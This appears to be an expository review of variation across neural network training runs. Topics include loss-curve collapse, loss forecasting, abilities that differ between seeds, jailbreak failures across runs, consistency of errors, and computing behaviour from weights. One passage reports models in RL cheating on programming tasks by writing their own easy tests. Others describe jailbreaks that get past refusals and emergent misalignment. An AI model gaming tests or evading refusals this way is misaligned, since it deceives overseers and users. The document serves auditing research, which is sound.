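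Vyas and colleagues found that networks of different widths diverge during training, while Qiu and colleagues found that their curves coincide throughout. Both patterns follow from the same formula. Suppose again that μ = ν = ½, and that models with p = 100 and p = 10,000 are trained for equal amounts of time. At t = 1, their removable losses are 1.1 and 1.01, a gap of about 9%. At t = 100, they are 0.2 and 0.11, almost a factor of two apart, but the gap between models with p = 10,000 and p = 1,000,000 is still only about 9%. Larger models stay close to each other for longer, as Vyas and colleagues observed.

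Qiu and colleagues instead compare the smallest model at t = 100 with the middle one at t = 10,000, when each has finished training. Vyas and colleagues had explicitly limited their conclusion to a fixed training time and left open what happens when training time and width grow together.

Collapse is therefore the weaker kind of agreement for an auditor. In the example, the two models improved at the same relative pace but ended up very different, with removable losses of 0.2 and 0.02. The rescaled curve doesn't show whether they give similar answers to any particular question.

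### Families of language models

*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect in full-scale language-model training at the chip company Cerebras. The Celerity models in the paper had 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, widths from 640 to 2,048 and between 13 and 40 layers. Width, depth and batch size grew together, as they do in commercial model families.

The curves coincided if three things stayed the same across sizes: the number of training tokens per parameter, how the learning rate falls during training, and the optimizer's timescale, which is roughly the share of training over which it averages its updates before weight decay makes old ones fade. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models did not coincide, because neither the tokens per parameter nor the timescale was constant across the family.

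Models of different sizes matched closely at 80 tokens per parameter. At 234, the larger models departed from the common curve late in training because their loss on the training data fell more than expected. Their loss on other text was as expected, so the mismatch between sizes again appeared on the training data.

Bergsma and colleagues used the common curve to find a fault in the training of a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The model's loss began to rise visibly only after 90% of training. They compared its curve with that of a 500-million-parameter model and found that the problem had begun at around 60%, when they restarted the job on different machines. They traced it to a numerical error in the loss code that occurred only at certain batch sizes. After they fixed the code and restarted from before the problem began, the run followed the common curve closely.

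The curve also saved them computing power. They could predict the best weight decay after 30% of training for models with 1.7 billion parameters, and after 10% for models with 3.3 billion, by matching the partial curves to predictions based on models with 111 million parameters.

An auditor with access to training logs could use the same comparison to check that a run went as the developer intended. The comparison would detect only faults that affect the average loss. A few thousand poisoned documents among trillions of tokens might change a model's behavior in rare situations without noticeably changing the loss curve.

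Collapse also occurs outside language models. *Abra* (2026) reports it for six image generators of different sizes, whose loss curves matched to within the noise after the first 15% of training. The losses were so noisy that they had to be smoothed for the comparison.

### Forecasting the loss of a large model

The common curve gives the shape of a training run but not its height. Developers can estimate the height by training several small models, fitting a power law to their final losses and extending it to the planned size. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, combined the two at Meta. In a slightly rearranged form, their forecast is

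loss after a fraction x of training = B + Φ(x) × (predicted final loss − B)

Φ is the common curve, which equals 1 at the end of training, and B is a fitted constant. A fit to models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters forecast the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. This was a modest extrapolation, since the larger model was less than twice the size of the largest one in the fit.

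A much larger test used MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active for any one token. Microsoft had trained it on 50 trillion tokens and published loss data for it and for five much smaller models. Bu and colleagues fitted the common curve to the smaller models and to the first three of MAI-Base-2's 95 recorded checkpoints. They forecast the loss at the remaining checkpoints with an average error of 0.34%, and the final loss to within 0.3%. MAI-Base-2 used about 130 times as much computing power as the largest of the five smaller models. Microsoft repeated some of the training data but matched the amount of repetition across sizes, which may have kept the repetition from making the forecast less accurate.

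The test is less demanding than it looks. Bu and colleagues made their forecast after the run had finished, using Microsoft's formula for the final loss. The percentages are also relative to the total loss. Microsoft's formula gives a final loss of about 0.80, of which 0.70 is a constant that no amount of computing power would remove. An error of 0.3% in the total is therefore about 2% of the part that depends on scale.

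In *About Delphi*, Marin, which develops open models, describes using its smaller models to predict the final loss of one with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. The team registered the forecast before the result was known. It was within 0.2% of the actual loss, and the smaller runs used 300 times less computing power than the large one.

Bu and colleagues also varied the ratio of width to depth from 32 to 320 in models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, so the depth-to-width ratio L/n ranged from about 0.03 down to 0.003. In random networks without residual connections, L/n determines how far a network departs from its infinite-width description. In these trained models, the rescaled loss curves looked the same across the tenfold range, though Bu and colleagues still recommend keeping the ratio fixed.

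Forecasts become less secure when the planned model differs from the small ones in more than scale. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, point out a weakness in using the same number of tokens per parameter, k, for every small model. Suppose the removable loss is

F × p^(−α) + G × t^(−α)

with the same exponent α for parameters and tokens, which is close to what researchers usually find. If t always equals k × p, this becomes

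(F + G × k^(−α)) × p^(−α)

The small models then determine only the sum in brackets. Many combinations of F and G fit them equally well, and these combinations give the same prediction for a larger model with the same ratio but different predictions for one with, say, ten times as many tokens per parameter. Models trained at the fixed ratio that makes loss curves coincide are thus a poor basis for predicting what happens when a developer changes that ratio.

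Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that standard confidence intervals are too narrow when a forecast extends to more compute than the existing runs used, because they are calculated on the assumption that the fitted formula is correct.

The accuracy of the fit also depends on the test text. Bu and colleagues tested their method on ten published models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using 11 collections of text. The average error ranged from 0.3% to 1.3% across collections, but the worst single errors were between 3.5% and 6.9%. They also found similar common curves for some benchmark scores, such as accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. Those scores are averages over many questions, so a forecast of them does not show which questions a particular model will get wrong.

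## Why can one ability vary between training runs when the average loss does not?

Developers can forecast the average loss of a large model to within a fraction of a percent, and the loss varies less between seeds as the model gets wider. One training run can still produce an ability that the next run lacks with little change in the average loss, because the loss averages over so many predictions. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on adding long numbers, and that a model that can't add has a loss 5 higher on those tokens. Its average loss is then only 0.00005 higher, which is too small to notice on a curve that ends near 2.

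Many such differences can also cancel out. Suppose there are 1,000 abilities, and each run has a 50% chance of learning each one, independently of the others. About 95% of runs will learn between 470 and 530 of them, so the runs look similar on average, even though any two differ on about 500 abilities.

### Two clusters behind one average

Suppose that a run scores 90 on a test if it learns the ability and 0 if it doesn't, and that larger models are more likely to learn it.

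| Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 30% | 27 | 0 | 41 |
| 50% | 45 | 0 or 90 | 45 |
| 70% | 63 | 90 | 41 |
| 99% | 89 | 90 | 9 |

Each run scores either 0 or 90, so as the chance of success rises from 30% to 70% with model size, the mean over many runs at each size climbs steadily from 27 to 63. A researcher who trains only one model at each size sees a single 0 or 90 instead of that mean, and may conclude that the ability switches on at a particular size.

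If greater width raises the chance of success, it at first makes a single run harder to predict, since the standard deviation grows from 9 to 45. More width makes the outcome more certain only once most runs succeed.

Variation in one ability between training runs is compatible with the theorems about wide networks. At any finite width, a small difference in the starting weights can determine which of two solutions a network reaches, and Glasgow and Bruna's bound is weak for networks that learn slowly at first.

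### Addition and counting with hundreds of seeds

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked for such clusters by training small transformers from 200 seeds at each size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. They wrote the answer backwards and had hints about each digit's position, which makes the task easier. The researchers varied width and depth separately, using widths from 64 to 768 with six layers, and depths from 1 to 12 layers at a width of 512.

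The smallest models all failed on the longer numbers. Once models reached a width of 128, or three layers, some runs did very well while others still failed, and few scored in between. The most common score jumped only at a larger size. The share of runs that scored above 20%, and the average score of those runs, rose gradually with size, except for a jump between two and three layers. A developer who trained one model per size would probably have overestimated the size at which the ability first appears.

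A second task was to count from one number to another. The models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers, and the test used sequences of 60. At every width tested, one-layer models were nearly perfect at length 30 and failed at length 60 on every seed, so the failures were entirely predictable. The models needed more layers to succeed at length 60, although depth also makes random networks more variable.

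In four-layer networks, increasing the width lowered the share of successful runs over part of the range, then raised it again. The successful runs kept improving throughout the range. At the largest sizes, no runs failed at counting, but some still failed at addition.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn English statements into questions. Every training example fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a wrong rule, which moves whichever auxiliary verb comes first. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the wrong rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The three-layer models scored around 70% on such sentences, and few of the 80, each trained with a different random seed, applied either rule consistently. With six layers, most models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The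 deeper models were each more consistent but differed more from one another. Both the six-layer models that scored 100% and those that scored 0% would have got nearly full marks on an ordinary test with sentences like those in training.

Clusters can also arise because runs learn the same thing at different times. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained small networks on arithmetic with remainders, which they first memorize and much later learn to do properly. Across ten configurations with five seeds each, the time to proper learning typically varied by 8% between seeds, but it varied by 18% in a configuration close to the boundary beyond which networks never got past memorizing. If learning takes 100,000 steps on average, give or take 18,000, and a developer stops at 100,000, about half of the runs will have the ability. Doubling the width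 made learning only about 1.2 times faster, while doubling the data made it four times faster.

However, *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), a paper on Bayesian deep learning, reports that more training data can make the result of a single run less reliable, because the variance between runs can spike over a range of training-set sizes.

### Are the jumps only in the metric?

As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities are missing from smaller models and appear abruptly above a certain scale. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the abruptness may come from the choice of metric.

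Small, steady gains in accuracy on each digit can look like a jump in accuracy on whole answers when an answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. For 40-digit answers, if the digits are independent and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, of the answers right. At 99% per digit, it gets 67% of them right, and at 99.9%, it gets 96%.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves a formal version of this. If the error on each part of an answer shrinks like λ^(−α) as the scale λ grows, then an answer with k parts needs a scale about k^(1/α) times larger to pass a given score than an answer with one part does. With 40 parts and α = ½, the scale must be about 1,600 times larger.

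Scoring by exact match could also create false clusters, because it can turn a modest spread in accuracy per digit into a split between runs that nearly always fail and runs that nearly always succeed. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced it with a measure that has no threshold: the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, averaged over the test. The runs still formed two clusters. This measure counts only the worst token in each answer, but averaging over all tokens would hide the rare errors that make a long answer wrong.

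Other evidence also suggests that the metric explains most sudden abilities, but not all of them. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters and tested it on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Its results jumped after about 800 billion tokens, both in accuracy and on a continuous measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes work by Du and colleagues in which certain abilities appeared only once the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even on continuous metrics. According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer's team found that 8% of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, stayed abrupt.

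### A test with pretrained language models

Training hundreds of full-sized language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with two finished models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 sets of random weights.

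When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25% or above. With more than 20% MMLU data, all 80 models scored around 25% or better. The larger model did so consistently at 10%.

Random guessing earns 25% on this exam, so a model that scores near zero has failed to give valid answers. The split at 10% therefore mostly reflected whether a model had learned the multiple-choice format, and much less what it knew. The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, but the training loss of the 80 runs had a smooth distribution with a single peak, so a developer could not have used it to identify which models could take the exam.

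The experiment provides weaker evidence about fresh training runs than the small-transformer results do. All 80 models kept most of the same pretrained weights, which probably made them more alike than independently trained models would be. But destroying the output layer and repairing it with limited data may have caused failures that ordinary training would not.

The comparison between sizes is also uneven because the larger model trained for five passes over the data and the smaller one for two. Some of the larger model's consistency may come from the extra training, and its loss on MMLU still formed clusters that were not visible in its accuracy scores. The two Qwen models also differ in depth as well as width. The addition and counting experiments are still the best evidence about width alone, but their widest models were far narrower than a frontier model.

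### From the loss to a benchmark score

Developers also want to predict benchmark scores from the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

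Scores on the same commonsense quiz went up and down in one laboratory's models and improved smoothly in another's, although both laboratories had trained on some of the same text collections. Differences in the models, the question format or the number of answer choices may explain this. Some "trendless" results came from comparing models whose losses were too similar.

More recent work suggests that abilities are more predictable among models that share a training recipe. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of benchmark accuracy follows a simple power law if the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities, even across different architectures, as long as the pretraining data is the same.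 It adds that choosing the metric carefully removes some, but not all, of the irregularity. The link between loss and ability can also be weak in chemistry, where *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that loss fell steadily with scale while performance varied a lot between tasks.

To measure how much benchmark scores vary between seeds, Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting weights. The typical variation ranged from 0.2 points, on a benchmark with 10,000 questions, to 2.2 points, on one with 100. This is some evidence that averages are stable at a more realistic size. But all ten models still scored at chance on standard MMLU, so that test could not show whether seeds differ near a threshold. Ten runs are also too few to reliably find rare outcomes. If one run in twenty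 failed to learn some ability, there would be a 60% chance that none of the ten failed.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared individual answers. They trained ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly steady, but agreement between seeds on single multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For questions with four options, that means two models chose the same answer about 62% of the time. Agreement had been higher, about 0.7, near step 1,000, and then fell while the models went on learning. The only two outlier runs were both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss.

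### Which harmful requests a model refuses

The ability to refuse harmful requests depends on the training run in much the same way. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 150 models with a billion parameters each. They pretrained models on 25 datasets, using three seeds for each, then gave each of the 75 models the same safety training with two different seeds. They collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. They then measured how strongly any two models' failure rates correlated across the prompts, correcting for noise in the responses.

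| What two models share | Correlation of failures |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating pretraining on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as repeating it on different data. The correlation of 0.811 is high partly because some prompts defeat nearly every model and others hardly any, which makes all models look somewhat alike. Out of 91 types of attack, the most effective one on a given model was also the most effective on a model from another pretraining run in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when the two models shared a pretraining run.

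Failures largely carried over between training runs. The 10% of prompts that most often broke one model were only about 7% less likely to break models from another run on the same data. Auditors can therefore reuse a large collection of attacks, but they can't assume that a particular prompt or ranking will transfer.

Chang and colleagues estimate that the dataset accounts for about 49% of the variance in overall failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the seed of the safety training for 19%, with wide margins of error. When they compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23% of the time.

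Reusing the same seed made the models' failures only slightly more alike. One model was pretrained twice more with its original seed, on different hardware. The average correlation between any two of the three models' failures was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models trained on the same data with different seeds. Computers can round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and over a whole pretraining run these differences seem to matter almost as much as a new seed.

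Model size made little difference over the range tested. For one dataset, the correlation between pretraining seeds was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at a billion. These models are all small, because few developers train a large model several times. The automated judge was also inaccurate. It counted about 53% of responses to the jailbreaks as failures to refuse, and a check against human labels reduced this to 28%. However, human labels for four of the models showed the same pattern of closer agreement within a pretraining run.

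The near-perfect agreement between models from the same pretraining run fits the kernel account of fine-tuning. The larger differences that Fraser and colleagues found may come partly from LoRA, which adds small matrices whose starting weights are partly random. In Chang and colleagues' safety training, the seed changed only the order of the examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also varied the seed of LoRA fine-tuning, which changed both the starting weights and the data order. The variation between runs was roughly twice the error usually reported for a single model's score.

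*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes a case where loss and safety went together. It studies models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers varied the learning schedule to look for a run that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no convincing example. They searched on only one narrow task, again starting from already trained weights.

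Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, can be much less repeatable. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on programming problems where it could cheat, for example by writing its own easy tests. They ran each of eight training recipes ten times and recorded when at least half of the model's attempts involved cheating. For each recipe, they used the median of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The prediction was off by 24% on average, and by 45% for the least repeatable recipe. The average rises to 27% without one recipe that had an error of zero, probably because cheating never reached half of attempts before training ended.

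A simulator did better than those five real runs. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it predicted the larger model's median starting time for cheating with an average error of 11%. It tracks how often each training problem leads to correct answers or cheating, and how success at one problem affects the others. It produced 100 simulated runs for each recipe, so it could estimate a range of starting times without predicting any single run exactly. The simulator needed sample answers from the larger model before that model was trained, and both models trained on the same problems.

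## Do larger models make more consistent errors?

Even a single trained model can answer the same question differently each time because it chooses tokens at random, and the differences can build up over long chains of reasoning and actions. The theory of wide networks does not describe this variation. The studies of repeated answers compare models of different overall size, so they cannot isolate the effect of width.

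Hägele and colleagues studied this variation using error incoherence, the share of a model's total error that is variance rather than bias. Two models can have the same error but very different incoherence. Suppose two models repeatedly take a ten-question test with four options per question, and both get half of their answers right. Model A always gets the same five questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. Model B gets every question right half of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random.

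We can calculate the error by writing each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. A wrong answer differs from the right one in two places, so its squared error is 2. Both models have an average squared error of 1. Model A's answers never vary, so all of its error is bias. Model B's average answer is ½ for the correct option and ⅙ for each of the others. Its squared bias is (½)² + 3 × (⅙)² = ⅓, and the remaining ⅔ is variance.

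| Model | Average error | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 1 | ⅓ | ⅔ | 67% |

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on logarithms, but they found similar patterns with squared error.

### Models and tasks

The experiments were run in summer 2025 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of these are now well behind the best models. The tasks were GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; the MMLU exam; SWE-Bench, in which a model repairs real software; and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. The models made at least 30 attempts at each question or task. On GPQA and MMLU, they made three attempts with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt.

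On SWE-Bench, where automatic tests check each repair, error incoherence over many tests is roughly the chance that a failed test would pass if the model did the task again. This is because a test that passes with probability p has an average error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so its incoherence is p.

### Longer reasoning

The clearest result, from Hägele and colleagues, is that error incoherence was higher on questions where a model typically used more reasoning tokens. It was also higher on software tasks that took more actions. On GPQA, incoherence rose with reasoning length in almost the same way for Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones got more answers right.

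Difficulty could explain this, because models reason longer on harder questions and may end up guessing. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared longer-than-median attempts with shorter ones at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher incoherence but nearly the same accuracy.

This comparison controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but it does not prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support any of them, so longer attempts would end in more varied answers whichever model wrote them. An attempt may also run long because the model switched between options several times.

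When Hägele and colleagues deliberately raised the models' reasoning budgets, however, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An auditor can therefore treat unusually long reasoning as a warning sign, but should not assume that cutting it short would make the model more consistent.

Averaging several answers reduced variance much more. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, and bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is impractical for real-world actions, which a model usually cannot undo and retry.

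### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, which they measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about each question. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but incoherence did not rise for Meta's Llama 3. In a revised blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error incoherence as inconsistent.

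A rising share of variance does not mean that answers vary more. Suppose that a small model and a large one each answer 100 questions 20 times:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong in the same way | 50 | 5 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 50 (80% of the time) | 95 (95% of the time) |
| Wrong answers out of 2,000 | 1,200 | 195 |
| Answers that differ from its usual one | 200 | 95 |
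| Differing answers ÷ wrong answers | 17% | 49% |

The large model changes its answer less than half as often and makes far fewer errors, but the ratio in the last row almost triples. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this ratio is approximately what the logarithmic version of error incoherence measures when each answer is a single letter. That version averages answers by giving almost all the weight to the most common one. If the most common answer is correct, the bias is close to zero and every wrong answer counts as variance.

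They illustrate the problem with invented answers to a three-option question. A model that is right eight times out of nine has an incoherence of 1.000, the maximum. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and is right once has an incoherence of 0.125. Calculating incoherence with squared error gives 0.89 and 0.11 for the same answers, so switching to that formula would not help much.

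Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true on GPQA.

The two sets of results are compatible. Larger models change their answers less often, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes can be slips that another attempt would correct. The objection does not explain the result about reasoning length, because the ratio tends to rise with accuracy, and accuracy was lower on the questions that took longer reasoning.

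Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a similar pattern in single tokens by comparing the probabilities from smaller Qwen3 models with those from the 32-billion-parameter model. As the models grew, the average gap and the spread of the gap across possible tokens both shrank, but the average gap shrank faster. The spread's share of the total squared gap therefore rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. These percentages measure disagreement with a larger model rather than with the truth, so they cannot be compared directly with error incoherence.

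### The synthetic optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. Each model received its current position as a string of digits and predicted the next step. The researchers ran each model for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, using its predictions to update its position.

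Larger models got closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. After a while, small models could no longer follow the path and stopped making progress, which limited their variance.

However, this experiment measured variance across different inputs to one model, not across repeated answers to the same input. The models always chose the most likely digit, so they would follow the same path every time from a given starting point. The largest of these transformers was also 6,400 times smaller than the largest Qwen3 model in the study.

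### What "incoherent" means

Error incoherence is much narrower than what people usually mean by incoherence, which is contradicting yourself or working against your own goals. A broken model that answered "A" to every question would have an error incoherence of zero. After critics objected to the word "incoherence", Hägele and colleagues replaced it with "error incoherence" and stressed that the term describes the makeup of the errors, not their number.

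The larger dispute is over what the measure implies for safety. Hägele and colleagues argue that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained the model to have. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* takes the measurements seriously but argues that the conclusion for governance does not follow from them.

Bias on an exam usually comes from missing knowledge, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question does not necessarily have the wrong goal. If this bias shrinks as models grow, that is only weak evidence about whether larger models will pursue goals their developers did not intend.

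One critic also imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its high incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that this would be a much better situation, because any unintended goal would differ from one attempt to the next. He also expects measured trends in error types to predict the behavior of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

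That reply holds only if the trends seen on questions with known answers also apply to goals that a model might hide. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not test this. They also warn that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, bias could come to dominate its errors as it becomes more capable.

Graham and colleagues point out that answers can also vary for reasons other than error, since a question may be ambiguous or a model may have no preference between the options. In an experiment they cite, researchers added a neutral option to forced choices between the lives of people from different countries. GPT-4o chose that option every time, so some of its earlier variation may have come from indifference.

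### Newer models

To rule out these explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that either had clear answers or involved high stakes. They asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, each question 20 times, and had another AI model group the answers into mutually incompatible positions. On average, the models took the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions.

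A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on examples of insecure code took the equivalent of about 2.4 positions. Fine-tuning does not change a model's width, so the difference came from training. This version also became worse at math, but other fine-tuned versions contradicted themselves without becoming worse at math.

Models that carry out longer tasks are less consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the developer allowed it. If a model succeeds with frequency p, its consistency on the task is

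(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their results vary more. But a weak model also gets a perfect score on any task it fails every time, so some of the smaller models' consistency may come from repeated failure.

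Results are also mixed for other kinds of consistency. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions without changing their meaning and turned off random sampling. Larger Qwen3 models gave more consistent answers but still changed some. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's preference for an option grows as the option improves. Among the GPT-5.4 models, consistency did not rise steadily with size, and reasoning helped more than size did. The smallest model with reasoning on passed a strict version of the test 58.2% of the time, compared with 41.3% for the standard model with reasoning off.

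### Finding each kind of error

An auditor who asks the right question will see a consistent error on the first attempt. If an error appears in only 5% of attempts, the auditor needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in 1%, the auditor needs 299. With the 20 attempts per question that Graham and colleagues used, an auditor would have a 36% chance of missing an error that appears in 5% of attempts.

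A steady average can hide this kind of inconsistency. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of a coding test with GLM-5.1. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but the model passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. A single run would have shown only a pass or a fail for each of those 16.

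Even the average can be too noisy for close comparisons. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench tasks and found that a single run's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they chose. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36.

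The type of error also determines what a developer can do about it. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer removes many inconsistent errors, but not consistent ones.

In the invented example of 100 questions, asking each question once would reveal all 50 of the small model's consistent errors and all five of the large model's. But it would reveal only about five of the 95 questions that the large model sometimes gets wrong.

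## Can behavior be computed from a wide network's weights without running it?

The rarer a failure is, the more often an auditor has to run a model to see it. Someone who has the weights could in principle calculate the failure rate without running the model, since the weights and the distribution of inputs determine it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, have found a way to do this kind of calculation for wide networks with random weights. It gives an average over inputs for one network, which is much closer to what an auditor needs than an average over many networks.

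### The problem and the usual solution

Wu and colleagues consider a fully connected ReLU network with L hidden layers of n neurons and no biases. Each weight is drawn at random from a Gaussian with variance 2/n, the critical setting for ReLU. Each input is a list of n independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all such inputs, given the weights.

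The usual solution, Monte Carlo sampling, is to draw N random inputs, run the network on each and average the outputs. Its expected squared error is the variance of a single output divided by N. Wu and colleagues divide all squared errors by that variance, so the expected error with N inputs is exactly 1/N, and an error of one in a million takes a million runs.

### Following a distribution through the layers

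The method, cumulant propagation, summarizes all the inputs at once by tracking the neurons' cumulants (mean, variance, lopsidedness and so on) up to some order K. These cover groups of neurons as well as single ones, so order 2 includes the covariance of every pair and order 3 includes relations among three neurons.

The calculation goes through the network layer by layer:

1. Start from the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
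2. Carry the cumulants through the weight matrix. A neuron's total is a weighted sum, so its mean is the same weighted sum of the previous means. Covariances involve products of two weights, third cumulants products of three, and so on. This step adds no error of its own.
3. Carry the cumulants through ReLU, using an approximation that ignores everything above order K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every hidden layer, apply the last weight matrix and read off the means.

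Width makes step 3 accurate because it brings each total's distribution over inputs closer to a bell curve. The third cumulants are zero over random networks but usually not over the inputs to one particular network, so the algorithm has to calculate them.

To handle ReLU, Wu and colleagues rewrite it as a sum of Hermite polynomials: 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. When z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, these polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, and

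ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5 × z + 0.199 × (z² − 1) + …

The constant 0.399 is the average output. The other coefficients determine how much of the covariance between two neurons survives. If two such totals have covariance r, the covariance after ReLU is

0.5² × r + ½ × 0.399² × r² + …

At a width of 256, r is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06, for two different neurons. The r term is then about 0.016 and the r² term 0.0003, so dropping everything after the r term causes an error of only about 2%, and less in a wider network.

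Widening a layer does not make the r term alone a better estimate of variance. A neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so r is 1 at any width. The r term gives 0.25, but the true variance after ReLU is 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances exactly. When they removed this correction and a related one, the method's error no longer fell as width increased.

### A small example by hand

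Take two inputs, pass each through its own ReLU, subtract one result from the other and apply ReLU again:

output = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂))

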